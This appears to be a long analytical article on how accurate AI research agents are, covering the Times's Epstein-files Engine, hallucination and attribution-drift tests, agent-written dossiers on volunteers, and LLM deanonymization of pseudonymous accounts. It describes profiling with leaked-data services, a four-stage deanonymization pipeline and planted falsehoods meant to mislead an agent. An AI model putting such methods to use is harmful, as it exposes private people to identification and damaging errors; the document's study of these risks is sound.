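In the simplest case, a reporter enters only a name. A language model then writes queries in SQL, a language for searching databases, and runs them on three collections: the Epstein files from this and earlier releases, the Times's own archive, and a feed of other news organisations' headlines about Epstein. In the builders' example, the first query finds pages containing the name or a variant of it, the second finds the Times's past coverage of the person, and the third shows whether competitors are pursuing the same story. The Engine then combines the results into a report that cites the records it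 found.

Many tools for questioning documents retrieve the passages most similar to a question and write what looks like a final answer. The Engine's builders wanted the model mainly to plan the search, so that the cited records would remain the authority. This makes a report easier to check, but the search can still go wrong because a query for a name only matches text. It would return pages about both people named Peter Lowe and miss an email about "Pete" unless the model had included that variant.

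The comparison with existing coverage could also give a reporter false confidence. It helps establish whether a finding is new, but it can't corroborate a new finding, because there is no earlier coverage to support it.

AI wrote some of the searchable text. Many pages contain photographs or screenshots, so the Times used one model to detect them and another to write tags and captions. A reporter who finds a picture through its caption therefore has to look at the picture before relying on the caption.

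### The duplicate filter

The release contains many copies of the same pages, sometimes with new page numbers or different *redactions*, the blacked-out parts. To keep these copies from looking like news, the builders wrote a filter called Diff. It gives each page two numerical fingerprints, one for the meaning of its text and one for its appearance, and finds the page most similar to it. For two pages *p* and *q* that both have text and a visible image, the similarity score is

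*s*(*p*, *q*) = (*s*<sub>text</sub> + *s*<sub>vis</sub> + 1) / 3,

where *s*<sub>text</sub> and *s*<sub>vis</sub> are the similarities of the two fingerprints, each at most 1. The added 1 keeps the calculation from breaking down on blank pages. Diff flags a pair as duplicates when the score is at least 0.92. If the texts score 0.95 and the images 0.85, for example, the total is 2.80 / 3, or about 0.93, and Diff flags the pair.

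To test the filter, one annotator labelled a sample of 400 pairs. With the sample weighted to represent the whole release, Diff's recall was 86% and its precision only 28%, so most of the pairs it flagged were not exact duplicates. A threshold of 0.97 would have raised precision to 64% but cut recall to 26%. The builders chose the lower threshold during the reporting, guided by reporters' opinions of the answers, because they wanted to remove as many repeats as possible.

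Diff's low precision matters because the first query in the builders' example leaves out pages that Diff has flagged. Diff flagged about 630,000 pages in the January release. The annotator could not classify some pairs, so the precision could be between 21% and 43%, and roughly 360,000 to 500,000 of the flagged pages were not exact duplicates. A query that leaves out all of these pages skips 13% to 19% of the release, or less if the filter keeps one page of each pair.

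Many of these mistakes are harmless, such as two copies of a form filled in on different dates when the reporter wants neither. But they also include pages released twice with different redactions, where the second copy may show a name that is hidden in the first. A reporter who runs only the ordinary search might never learn that the second copy exists. Nguyen and colleagues call such pairs the most useful and the easiest to miss, and suggest using Diff to look for them deliberately.

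### What the usage figures measure

The Times told reporters not to trust the Engine's statistical claims, to treat its reports as fallible, to verify its findings against the cited documents, and to always add original reporting. Abu-Fadel adds that journalists must complete training in legal standards before they get access.

The first caution is especially relevant to this collection. If an agent reports that a person's name appears 300 times in the files, it may have counted 100 emails that the government released three times each. Even a correct count would be weak evidence of how well the person knew Epstein, because a name can appear in a newspaper clipping or on somebody else's guest list.

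Between 9 February and mid-June, more than 100 journalists asked the Engine roughly 4,500 questions. Many wanted a profile of one person. Others looked for unreported payments, timelines of contact between two people, or coded language in Epstein's messages. In one case, the Engine tried to identify the author of an anonymous document from its style, and found similar writing where the author's name was not blacked out. Reporters also tested it, and some responded to irrelevant results by asking whether it had made something up or read beneath a redaction.

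At least 20 of roughly 60 targeted reports contributed to published articles on subjects from politics to sports. For one article, a reporter gave the Engine a list of questions about a well-known figure in British politics. The Engine answered each with cited documents, and the Times published the story days later.

These figures are good evidence that reporters found the Engine useful, but 20 out of 60 does not mean that its precision was 33%. A report that contributed to an article may have contained ten findings, nine of which the reporter rejected. Another report may have been entirely correct but about something the Times did not want to publish. The paper gives precision and recall for the duplicate filter, but not for the Engine's answers.

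Nguyen and colleagues, who built the Engine, write that many of the queries that led to no story concerned living people and unproven allegations. They add that the Times's verification standard worked "precisely because most leads did not survive it". The high rejection rate suggests that reporters did not simply publish what the Engine gave them, but a standard that rejected leads at random could also reject most of them. Judging whether the standard worked would require knowing whether it rejected the right leads and whether any false claims reached print.

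The rejection rate is also weak evidence of how reliable the Engine is. A lead can fail because the agent misread a document or confused two people, but it can also fail because no second source would talk, the person had a convincing explanation, or another newspaper published the story first. Only the first two are the agent's errors. An agent could describe every email accurately and still produce mostly leads that fail, since an email that mentions a man at a dinner is rarely proof that he did anything wrong. If reporters noted why they dropped each lead, the Times could estimate the Engine's precision from work that its staff already do.

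Such notes would still not measure recall, because a reporter who checks every citation learns nothing about the pages that no query found. Nobody has read all three million pages to list what the Engine should have reported. The Times could measure recall on a few thousand pages by having reporters read them in full and comparing their notes with the Engine's answers.

The tool's developers wrote the paper, and the colleagues who trained reporters to use the tool edited the text. The developers describe the paper as mainly a record of a deployment and say they ran no controlled study of whether the archive and the headlines helped. The usage counts come from the Times's own team. In late July, the Times combined its various agents into a successor, News Agent, for which Abu-Fadel found no independent measure of accuracy. The newspaper has since applied the approach to confidential records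 from Cornell University and about 155,000 pages of UFO documents from seven countries, but it hasn't disclosed which models it uses.

### How an opinion becomes a fact

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) measured the accuracy of other document tools on a much smaller collection. The collection contained 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. The researchers put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents with citations. The questions ranged in specificity from the main arguments for a ban to point-by-point information from particular court cases.

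The researchers repeated each question with 10, 100 and all 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. One of them read the resulting 40 answers sentence by sentence. Twelve answers (30%) contained at least one *hallucination*, a statement that the documents did not support. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM.

NotebookLM's lower rate of faulty answers fits the idea that citations keep a model closer to its sources, and the researchers recommend that newsrooms choose tools of this kind. But that rate is based on 2 faulty answers out of 15, compared with 10 out of 25 for the other two tools combined. If all three tools were equally prone to error, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

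The tools rarely invented people or got numbers wrong, although they fabricated a few quotations. More often, they added plausible claims about the documents that had no basis in the text, such as that an article was "written for a general audience". They also removed attributions, presenting a senator's opinion at a hearing as undisputed fact about the dangers of TikTok, and concerns quoted in a news article as their own assertions. Sometimes a tool wrote that something "is seen as" a threat without saying by whom.

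The researchers call this change *attribution drift*. In the road-contract case, the losing bidder's complaint would become "the councillor looks after her own", and then perhaps "the councillor has a history of favouritism". An editor who checked only names and dates would miss the change. To catch it, she would have to go back to the letter and check who made the claim and what they stood to gain.

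An AI analyst in the METR inquiry made a similar error when it accepted the attacking agents' approval of one another as an excuse. Attribution is especially important in the Epstein files because an email may contain gossip, a boast or a lie, which an agent could wrongly report as fact.

Zach Seward, one of the builders of the Engine, warned at a conference that AI conveys trust through its design while "flattening source material into an objective truth" (Daudens, 2026, *Your journalism. Someone else's AI. Now what?*). Citations help a reporter check the source material only if she follows them.

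The TikTok test dates from July and August 2025, and the companies have since replaced these models. With only 40 answers on one subject and a single annotator, it can't establish how often current tools make such errors. The researchers advise journalists to check whether a document makes an argument or only mentions the topic, and who made each claim.

Errors can also enter when an agent combines its notes. In *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025) tested three small models that run on a laptop, so that a newsroom doesn't have to send confidential documents to an AI company. Their system splits an investigation into five to seven searches, writes a report on each, and merges the reports. They used two collections, one of 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen and one of 64 articles and reports about AI's effect on the environment.

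The cited passages supported at least 92% of the claims in the separate reports. But the system could not correct errors, so any false statement in them passed unchanged into the final report. Qwen 3 14B, the most reliable of the three models, also added two severe errors and an invalid citation while merging its reports on the golf course. A reporter who checked all the separate reports but not the final one would have missed these.

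Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, did well on the golf course but badly on the environment. The researchers scored each report by adding 1 point for each minor hallucination, 2 for each major one and 3 for each critical one. GPT-OSS averaged 1.5 points on the golf course and 22.5 on the environment, where it often referred to documents and facts that had not come up in its search. The researchers suspect it was drawing on its training data, which probably contained far more about AI and the environment than about planning permission in Aberdeen.

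If so, the Epstein files would be a risky subject, because any large language model has been trained on a great deal of text about Epstein. A model might add a widely repeated rumour to its summary of a document that does not contain it. The Engine's citations should make this easier to catch, and its model is probably much stronger than these three. But a reporter who has read the same rumour may not notice that it is missing from the document.

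### Which leads are worth following

Even if every statement in a report is accurate, the agent may have chosen the wrong things to report. Hagar looked at both accuracy and the choice of what to report when he tested FieldGuide, a tool that gives an agent a map of the topics in a document collection before it starts reading. He used 38 documents that the Chicago Police Department had released, including incident reports, training materials and purchase records.

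An agent running on GPT-5.5 did five tasks under each of three conditions: with direct access to the files, with a search tool that returned matching passages, and with FieldGuide. In four of the tasks, it had to provide information, such as an account of a use-of-force incident. In the fifth, it had to suggest five possible leads for a news story.

Hagar compared the 15 responses with the documents and found nine errors, eight of them minor. With FieldGuide, for example, the agent got the total number of pages wrong and left out the names of two officers it had been asked to identify. None of the responses invented a source or made an unsupported central claim. These results are much better than those of the TikTok test, although the models, questions and documents all differed. The test also ran each condition only once per task, and Hagar, who built FieldGuide, did the audit himself.

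Several of the errors were in numbers, which supports the Times's warning about statistics. The only moderate error was in a lead about police purchases of ammunition, where the agent mistook part of an order for the whole and greatly understated the number of rounds. A newspaper that published the figure would have had to correct it, even though the records were genuine and the department had bought the ammunition.

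To judge the leads, Hagar, a journalist and a regular news reader each rated all 15 from 1 to 5, without knowing which condition had produced them. They gave one rating for quality, meaning that a lead was complete, specific and actionable, and another for newsworthiness. He measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>,

where *D*<sub>o</sub> is the disagreement observed and *D*<sub>e</sub> the disagreement to expect if the ratings were assigned by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. Alpha was 0.38 for quality and 0.22 for newsworthiness, so on newsworthiness the raters disagreed 78% as much as they would have by chance. Krippendorff himself recommended drawing not even tentative conclusions below about 0.67.

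Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because people want different things from an investigation. A journalist might value a lead that two phone calls could confirm, while a reader might find the subject dull. More raters would give a steadier average, but it would still hide these differences. An evaluator who uses expert ratings as a stand-in for truth should therefore not expect experts to agree on which leads are good, even when they agree on what the documents say.

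With that caution, the leads from the agent that could open the files directly had the highest average ratings, 3.60 for quality and 3.40 for newsworthiness. FieldGuide's leads averaged 2.73 and 2.80, and those from passage search averaged 2.40 and 2.13. FieldGuide used 27% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than direct access over the five tasks, and 61% fewer for generating leads. Hagar suggests that an agent that reads more selectively may miss oddities and connections between distant documents, which are often the basis of a story.

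Direct access is practical with 38 documents but not with three million pages, which any agent has to search selectively. Hagar proposes making the agent track which parts of a collection it hasn't visited and reserve some of its budget for unusual records. A reporter could then see where the agent hadn't looked. She would still have to check what it found, since the condition with the best-rated leads also produced the mistaken lead about ammunition.

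## Dossiers checked by the people they describe

People know many facts about their own lives, including some that no document contains, so they can check what a research agent writes about them. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) used this knowledge to test an agent in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*. They had it write dossiers on volunteers, then asked the volunteers to judge the results.

They are mainly concerned that cheap investigations by agents erode practical obscurity. But a dossier full of mistakes would be a weak threat to privacy, so they also had to find out how much of the material was true.

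### The volunteer study

The agent starts with a person's name and details that distinguish them from others with the same name. It then searches social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search leaked data. According to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), the agent had no access to closed government or company systems. The researchers have not released the agent because it could be misused.

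The extra information makes the test easier in one respect, because an agent told which Peter Lowe to look for is less likely to attribute the other Peter Lowe's conviction to him. A reporter who has only a name is likely to see more such mix-ups than the volunteers did.

The researchers produced about 140 dossiers, which averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 each. Eighty-nine volunteers read their own dossiers in full and completed a questionnaire. They rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, but nearly 97% found at least one error.

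The rating is only an overall impression. A closer check of the dossiers on 20 people gives a better idea of the agent's precision. About 95% of the claims were correct, about 3% were false, and about 2% could not be judged either way.

In one dossier, the agent identified a Facebook page as the profile of the volunteer's sister, but the family had made the page for its cat. The page was real and belonged to the right family, so checking that the link worked and led to a relevant page would not have caught the error.

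Another dossier wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements. The volunteer said such an accusation could ruin a career, according to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. An agent could make this kind of error by searching for a record of an award, finding none, and treating the gap as evidence against the person.

The researchers also tried to mislead the agent about one volunteer. They planted small, reversible falsehoods, such as a changed birth year and home town on social media and a thank-you to an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements. The agent wrote in its dossier that somebody seemed to be deliberately planting false information. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, which was to make the agent spend about 5% more of its budget on checking.

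This result is much better than that of Zhu and colleagues, whose open-source agents adopted planted false documents in more than half of reports. But it concerns one person, and the truth about that person was probably easy to find in several other places. Agents may be much easier to fool about someone with little information available.

### How errors accumulate

It may seem odd that 95% of claims were correct when 97% of reviewers found an error, but long dossiers make this likely. If each claim has the same chance *p* of being false, and errors are independent of one another, the chance that a dossier with *n* claims contains at least one error is

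1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being false, a dossier with 100 claims has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>) of containing at least one false claim. With 111 claims, the chance is 97%. A 12,800-word dossier probably contains more than 111 claims, since that would be only one every 115 words. With 300 claims, the average dossier would have nine false ones, and about one dossier in 10,000 would have none. The few volunteers who found no error may therefore have missed something.

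Making the agent somewhat more accurate would barely change this. If it halved its error rate to 1.5%, a dossier with 100 claims would still have a 78% chance of containing an error. For a 95% chance of an error-free dossier, the agent could make only about one false claim in 2,000.

Real errors are not independent. An agent that mistakes a cat for a sister may report the cat's home town, birthday and friends as the sister's. Suppose the 100 claims fall into 20 groups of five, and each group is entirely true or entirely false. With the same overall error rate of 3%, only 46% of dossiers would contain an error, and those would have six or seven false claims on average. Since nearly every volunteer found an error, the agent's mistakes can't have been confined to a few dossiers.

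Dependence also makes the 3% less certain. If the 20 closely checked dossiers had 100 claims each, a single dossier with 40 false claims would account for 2 of the 3 percentage points. A different 20 people could easily have produced a noticeably different figure.

Someone who receives a dossier with 100 claims can expect about three to be false, but doesn't know which three. If each claim takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes more than eight hours. At $72 an hour, the average rate of the private investigators the researchers hired for another part of the study, this would cost $600, six times as much as the dossier. Many users will be tempted to skip the checking.

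Most of the errors would do little damage. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed were considered potentially very harmful. If this share applies to all of the agent's errors, and the errors are independent, about a third of dossiers with 100 claims would contain at least one such statement. Profiling 10,000 people would cost about $1 million and produce 30,000 false claims, including 3,900 potentially very harmful ones.

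### The comparison with private investigators

The dossiers alone give little idea of the agent's recall. In a second experiment, Paleka and colleagues therefore set 88 questions in advance about seven volunteers. The questions covered matters such as family ties, relationships and where the person lived. The agent and three professional private investigators tried to answer them, with these results:

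| | Correct answers | Average cost per person investigated | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investigators | 55% | $284 | $41 |
| Agent, smaller budget | 55% | $16 | $2.30 |
| Agent, larger budget | 78% | $70 | $7.10 |

The last column follows from the other two, since 88 questions about seven people is 12 or 13 per person. The agent's extra answers cost about $19 each, which was more than its first answers but less than half as much as the investigators' answers. On 15 questions, the agent found an answer that none of the investigators found.

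The rules put the investigators at a disadvantage. Antipov writes that they could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some sources that are unavailable online. The comparison therefore covers only work that an agent can also do. A good investigator might learn more about a relationship from one conversation with a neighbour than from four hours of searching.

The investigators also worked for only about four hours per person. The agent's score rose by 23 percentage points with a larger budget, and the investigators' score might also have risen with another four hours. However, they could use their normal professional tools, paid databases and AI services, so the agent was not being compared with people limited to an ordinary search engine.

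Without abstention rates, readers also can't tell from the percentages whether the other answers were wrong or blank. An investigator who can't find a volunteer's address does no harm by leaving the answer blank, but might do harm by giving a stranger's address.

The 18-to-1 cost ratio comes from only seven subjects and three investigators, so the exact figure means little. The $16 presumably leaves out the researchers' time building the agent, while an investigator's fee has to cover all the costs of the business. But the agent would still be far cheaper even if its true cost were several times higher.

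The volunteers' estimates support the same conclusion. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce a comparable dossier, which would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rate. Of the volunteers, 12% doubted that a professional could do it at all. But most of them have presumably never investigated anyone, so the timed comparison is much better evidence than their guesses.

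### What people named in newspapers found

Knowing how people do at similar work helps in judging whether an error rate is high. Since 1936, researchers have been asking people named in newspaper stories to mark the errors. Mitchell Charnley published a study that year for which he had cut 1,000 articles out of three local newspapers and sent them to the people they cited. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) traces the method back to Charnley's study and applies it to ten European newspapers.

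Scott Maier's American survey, published in 2005, was much larger. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) describes the survey's four-page questionnaire, in which sources identified errors and rated the severity of each on a seven-point scale. Sources returned 3,287 of the 4,800 articles sent out.

| What people checked | Number checked | Share with a factual error |
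|---|---|---|
| US newspaper stories (Charnley, 1936) | 591 | 46% |
| US newspaper stories (Maier, 2005) | 3,287 | 48% |
| Swiss newspaper stories (2008) | 504 | 60% |
| Italian newspaper stories (2008) | 154 | 52% |
| Dossiers by the AI agent (2026) | 89 | 97% (errors of any kind) |

The Italian figure is the weakest, because only 15% of the people approached replied.

Maier's survey found a factual error rate of 48%, two points higher than the 46% Charnley found about 70 years earlier. Many accounts give 61% for Maier's survey instead. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain that this figure includes *subjective errors*, statements that the source considers misleading even if the facts are right. Charnley counted factual errors, such as wrong names, dates and quotations, and researchers began to count subjective errors separately only in the 1960s. Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *More errors in US newspapers*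 (2006) nevertheless compares the 61% with Charnley's 46% and concludes that American journalists had become more careless.

The dossiers look much worse than the newspapers in the table, but they are much longer. If a news story averages 600 words, a dossier is as long as 21 stories. When 48% of stories contain a factual error, the chance that 21 stories contain none is about one in a million.

Errors per word would be a fairer measure. Stray's website reproduces a table from Maier's paper in which the 2005 survey has 1.36 errors per story, counting both kinds, or about 29 errors in 21 stories. If a dossier makes one claim every 40 words, it has 320 claims, of which about 10 are false. By this rough calculation, the agent made fewer errors per word than the newspapers.

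I would be wrong to conclude much from this, since the two counts cover different things.

 

The factual errors that American sources marked most often were misquotations, in 21% of stories, and inaccurate headlines, in 15%. A dossier written from web pages has no headline and quotes no interviews. The sources mostly rated factual errors at around 3 on the seven-point scale, and Poynter (2012) quotes the researchers calling them "surprisingly tolerant of errors". But a false statement about someone's career in a dossier on their private life is more serious than a misspelled name in a story about a school fair.

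Porlezza and colleagues describe several newspaper surveys in which sources and reporters disagreed about what was an error. In one from 1982, sources found errors in nearly half of the stories, while the reporters often insisted the same stories were accurate. Its author concluded that many supposed errors were differences of opinion. Another study found that sources were less critical of reporters they knew personally.

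Two researchers proposed in 1979 to compare newspaper stories with official records instead. This removes the source's opinion, but most of what a newspaper prints has no official record, and neither does a dossier's account of when a relationship began.

In an Irish study from 2009, researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29 (54%). That rate is within the range that sources have reported elsewhere, which offers some reassurance about asking sources to identify errors, although the newspapers were different.

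The surveys also found errors that would otherwise have stayed hidden. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier writes that only about one in ten sources had told the newspaper about the errors they noticed. When he followed up 1,220 flawed stories, he found corrections for 23. A company that sells AI-written dossiers therefore could not treat a lack of complaints as evidence of accuracy, especially since the people described would rarely see the dossiers, whereas people can read what newspapers publish about them.

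### When the subject is a poor judge

The volunteers agreed to have their private lives investigated, which many people would refuse. People with a lot to hide probably volunteer less often, though at least one participant had concealed an affair. Volunteers may also have more material about them online than the average person, which would give the agent more evidence.

About 50 people did not complete the review of their dossiers. Some may have lacked the time to read 12,800 words, while others may have found their dossier upsetting or too inaccurate to be worth reviewing. If they would have given an average rating of 6 out of 10, including them would lower the overall rating from 8.2 to 7.4.

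Even an honest volunteer can't judge every claim. A dossier may cover things the volunteer knows no more about than the agent does, such as a grandparent's debts or a former partner's next relationship. Volunteers may also overlook a wrong date for something that happened fifteen years ago, or accept a flattering mistake without thinking.

When an agent investigates wrongdoing, the main problem is whether the people it describes respond honestly. Suppose 90% of an agent's damaging claims are true, but the people concerned admit only 30% of the true ones and deny all the false ones. An evaluator who relied on their answers would put the agent's precision at 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. Flattering claims can bias the estimate upward. If 90% are true and people accept all of those plus half of the false ones, the agent appears to have a precision of 95%.

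False denials can't have had a large effect on the volunteer study's overall result. Only about 3% of claims counted as false, so even if all of them were true and the volunteers had lied, the agent would have looked only about 3 points worse than it was. That figure doesn't limit how many errors volunteers missed or chose to accept. False denials could still matter a good deal for the damaging claims alone, because there are few of them. The volunteer accused of exaggerating their achievements had an obvious interest in rejecting the charge whether or not it was true, so a certificate or a former employer would be better evidence than their word.

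An admission is stronger evidence than a denial, since people seldom confess to discreditable things they haven't done. When the agent worked out that two relationships had overlapped, the volunteer called the finding correct and wrote that it "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". This is strong confirmation, which probably nobody else could have given so easily. If the councillor admitted that she had spoken to the official in a car park, an evaluator could mark the agent's claim as correct, but a denial would leave the question as open as before.

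Volunteers in a research project also have less reason to lie than a councillor whose job is at stake and whose answers might end up in the newspaper. A high accuracy rating from volunteers is therefore useful evidence about biographical facts, but little evidence of how often an agent is right when it accuses someone.

### Correct findings that people wanted to keep private

Besides the affair, the agent got private facts right in other dossiers, including a home address that the volunteer believed was not online, a family tie to a senior military officer, and a relative's stay in a psychiatric institution. It also found that one volunteer's father had disappeared years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know.

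About 80% of the volunteers found at least one fact they thought would be extremely hard to discover, and the median number of surprising findings was 11. In the questionnaire, 27% rated the potential harm from the information as high. Correcting every error in the dossiers would not reduce this kind of harm and might increase it, because readers would have more reason to believe the rest.

Some of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to take part. A volunteer can consent to an investigation of their own life, but the dossier may also describe a sister, a former partner or a missing father. In a commercial or police investigation, even the main subject would usually not have been asked.

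In the researchers' survey, 42% of participants said AI assistants should usually refuse requests to profile a person, and 14% said assistants should usually help. These participants had all been willing to let an agent investigate them, so people who would not have volunteered may well be more strongly opposed.

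## Identifying the people behind anonymous accounts

An agent that writes a dossier starts with a name and looks for facts about the person. Deanonymization goes in the opposite direction, from pseudonymous text to the writer's name. A wrong answer attributes the text to a stranger, but identifying the right person can do more harm, because they may have had a good reason to hide.

The most realistic test would use people who are truly anonymous, but nobody can check the agent's answers without knowing who those people are. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoided this problem by using people whose identities the researchers already knew. Some of these researchers later produced the dossiers.

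### Hiding people who were not hidden

The researchers collected 338 accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose owners had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised what each account had posted and removed anything that would lead straight to the owner, such as a personal website or a username from another site. It left in details that many people share, such as a university, an age group or a love of chess. The researchers knew who owned each account, but an agent had to work it out from the edited summary alone.

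The researchers also split individual accounts' posting histories in two and tested whether software could match the halves. One version separated people's posts in Reddit's largest film forum from their posts in smaller film forums. Another separated early posts from late ones and dropped a year of posts in between, so that the halves would not discuss the same events. This gave the researchers thousands of pairs they knew to be correct matches, but matching two halves of an account is a different task from finding its owner's name.

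An agent with web search tried to identify the people behind the Hacker News accounts and those in three smaller groups. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

| People in the test | Number | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing their careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% |
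| Scientists interviewed about AI | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 82% |

The agent named two-thirds of the Hacker News users but only a quarter of the people discussing their careers. Without direct identifiers, many of the career posts were general remarks about software jobs that thousands of engineers could have written. The published counts for Hacker News add up to 337, which leaves one account unexplained.

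### Interviews without an answer key

The scientists in the last row really were anonymous. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after redacting some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 interviews in which a scientist discussed published work. For each one, Li had a model search the web for the publication. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

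The model rated its confidence as "very high" for seven interviews. Li compared the transcripts with the publications by hand and accepted six of the matches. Finding the publication does not always identify the scientist, since most papers have several authors. But some of the six were theses, which have only one.

Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11, and they accepted nine after checking by hand. In the other two cases, the transcript contradicted something in the named academic's profile. They estimate that their agent found 50% more matches than Li did, but it also attempted more interviews, so the success rates are almost the same (27% for their agent and 25% for Li).

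In both studies, the people who ran the agent also decided which matches to accept. A close fit between a transcript and a paper is good evidence, but it might not distinguish a scientist from a colleague on the same project. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either experiment.

Li told Anthropic about the matches a day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had assured participants in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own technical skills, so a correct match could damage their working relationships.

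Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, later extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. In the first run, the agent gave confident answers for 124 of them, but 60 of those answers named Anthropic's dataset instead of a person. A second attempt at those 60 brought the number of interviews with a named individual to 72. Wen and Li then repeated the search up to four times for each and kept a name only if it came up in at least three runs. Of the 72, 42 passed, while the other 30 had looked just as convincing after a single run. Even the 42 could include errors, because the agent may find the same misleading page in every run.

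Wen and Li therefore built a test with known answers. They had a language model use public information to invent an interview with each of 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. The five best of 15 model configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews.

The models could suggest several names per interview. For six of the strongest configurations, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names they marked as high or very high confidence. Stated confidence was therefore a useful filter for these models. It was less useful for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose "very high" names were correct 97% of the time, while its "high" names were correct only 44% of the time.

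Success also depended on the person's job. On average, the configurations confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's employer, subject and publications are indexed online and together may fit only one person, whereas an actor shares each film credit with a large cast.

### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

An agent on the open web makes it hard to tell how much of the success comes from the language model and how much from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore divided the task into four stages and ran them on fixed collections of profiles:

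1. *Extract*: a model reads a person's posts and condenses them into a description of their work, interests and circumstances.
2. *Search*: software compares that description with thousands of others and draws up a shortlist of the most similar.
3. *Reason*: a model compares the shortlisted people with the original description in detail, and picks the best match or none.
4. *Calibrate*: each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the researchers accept only those above a chosen cut-off. Raising the cut-off produces fewer names but also fewer mistakes.

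The extraction stage is intrusive even without the other stages. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) used four cooperating agents to infer personal details from pseudonymous accounts. They found that the details were sensitive and were specific enough to help identify people.

In the main test of the full procedure, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They measured recall, the share of people whose account the procedure found, at cut-offs that gave 90% or 99% precision.

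| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, adapted from work on film ratings | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With the reasoning stage | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Reasoning doubled recall at the looser standard and raised it tenfold at the stricter one. It seems to help mainly in distinguishing true matches from near misses, which somebody would need to do before acting on an identification.

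The amount a person had written affected the results much more than the number of candidates did. At 90% precision, the full procedure identified 68.3% of people when there were 1,000 candidates and 55.2% when there were 89,000. In the film forums, it matched 3.1% of users whose posts in the two places had only one film in common, and 48.1% of those whose posts had ten or more in common.

### When most accounts have no findable owner

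Every Hacker News user in the agent's test had a public identity to find. A real collection of anonymous accounts would include many people who have left too little information online for anyone to identify them, and any name the agent gave for those accounts would be wrong.

Suppose somebody runs the agent on 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of which have a findable owner. If it names 67% of those owners correctly, as it did in the test, it produces 670 right names. In the test it also gave a wrong name for 25 of 338 accounts, or 7.4%, and at that rate it would produce 740 wrong names across the 10,000 accounts. Its precision would then be 670 out of 1,410, or about 48%, so each name would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even though the agent's error rates are the same as in the test.

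| Share of accounts with a findable owner | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,700 | 740 | 90% |
| 50% | 3,350 | 740 | 82% |
| 10% | 670 | 740 | 48% |
| 1% | 67 | 740 | 8% |

The 10% is invented, and nobody knows the true share for any large website. Applying the 7.4% to accounts without a findable owner is also an assumption, since the test contained no such accounts. The real rate for them could be lower, because an agent with little evidence may give no name, or higher, because an agent that would have named the right person if the owner were findable may name someone similar instead.

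Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary accounts, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often there. They conclude that a guess is likely to be correct whatever the setting. But the example above grants them the same rate of wrong guesses, and precision still falls by almost half. Their own later analysis includes this effect:

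precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR).

Here π is the share of accounts with a match, TPR is the share of those accounts given the right name, and FMR is the share of them given a wrong one. FPIR is the share of accounts without a match that are given any name. Setting π to 0.1, TPR to 0.67, and both FMR and FPIR to 0.074 gives the 48%.

The researchers applied this formula to the Reddit histories split by date, after adding 5,000 accounts that had no match. They report that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a strict cut-off would give about 9% recall at 90% precision.

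The data can't support a claim of 90% precision at that recall when matches are so rare. That precision would allow only about one wrong name per million unmatched accounts, and the test included only 5,000. The procedure must have given no wrong names to those 5,000 at the chosen cut-off, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.06%, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%.

If matches were more common, at 10% of accounts, an error rate of 0.06% would leave precision at about 94%, not counting wrong names given to accounts that do have a match. An attacker could therefore avoid most of the base-rate problem by accepting only the surest matches, but would then find 9% of the people who could be found instead of most of them.

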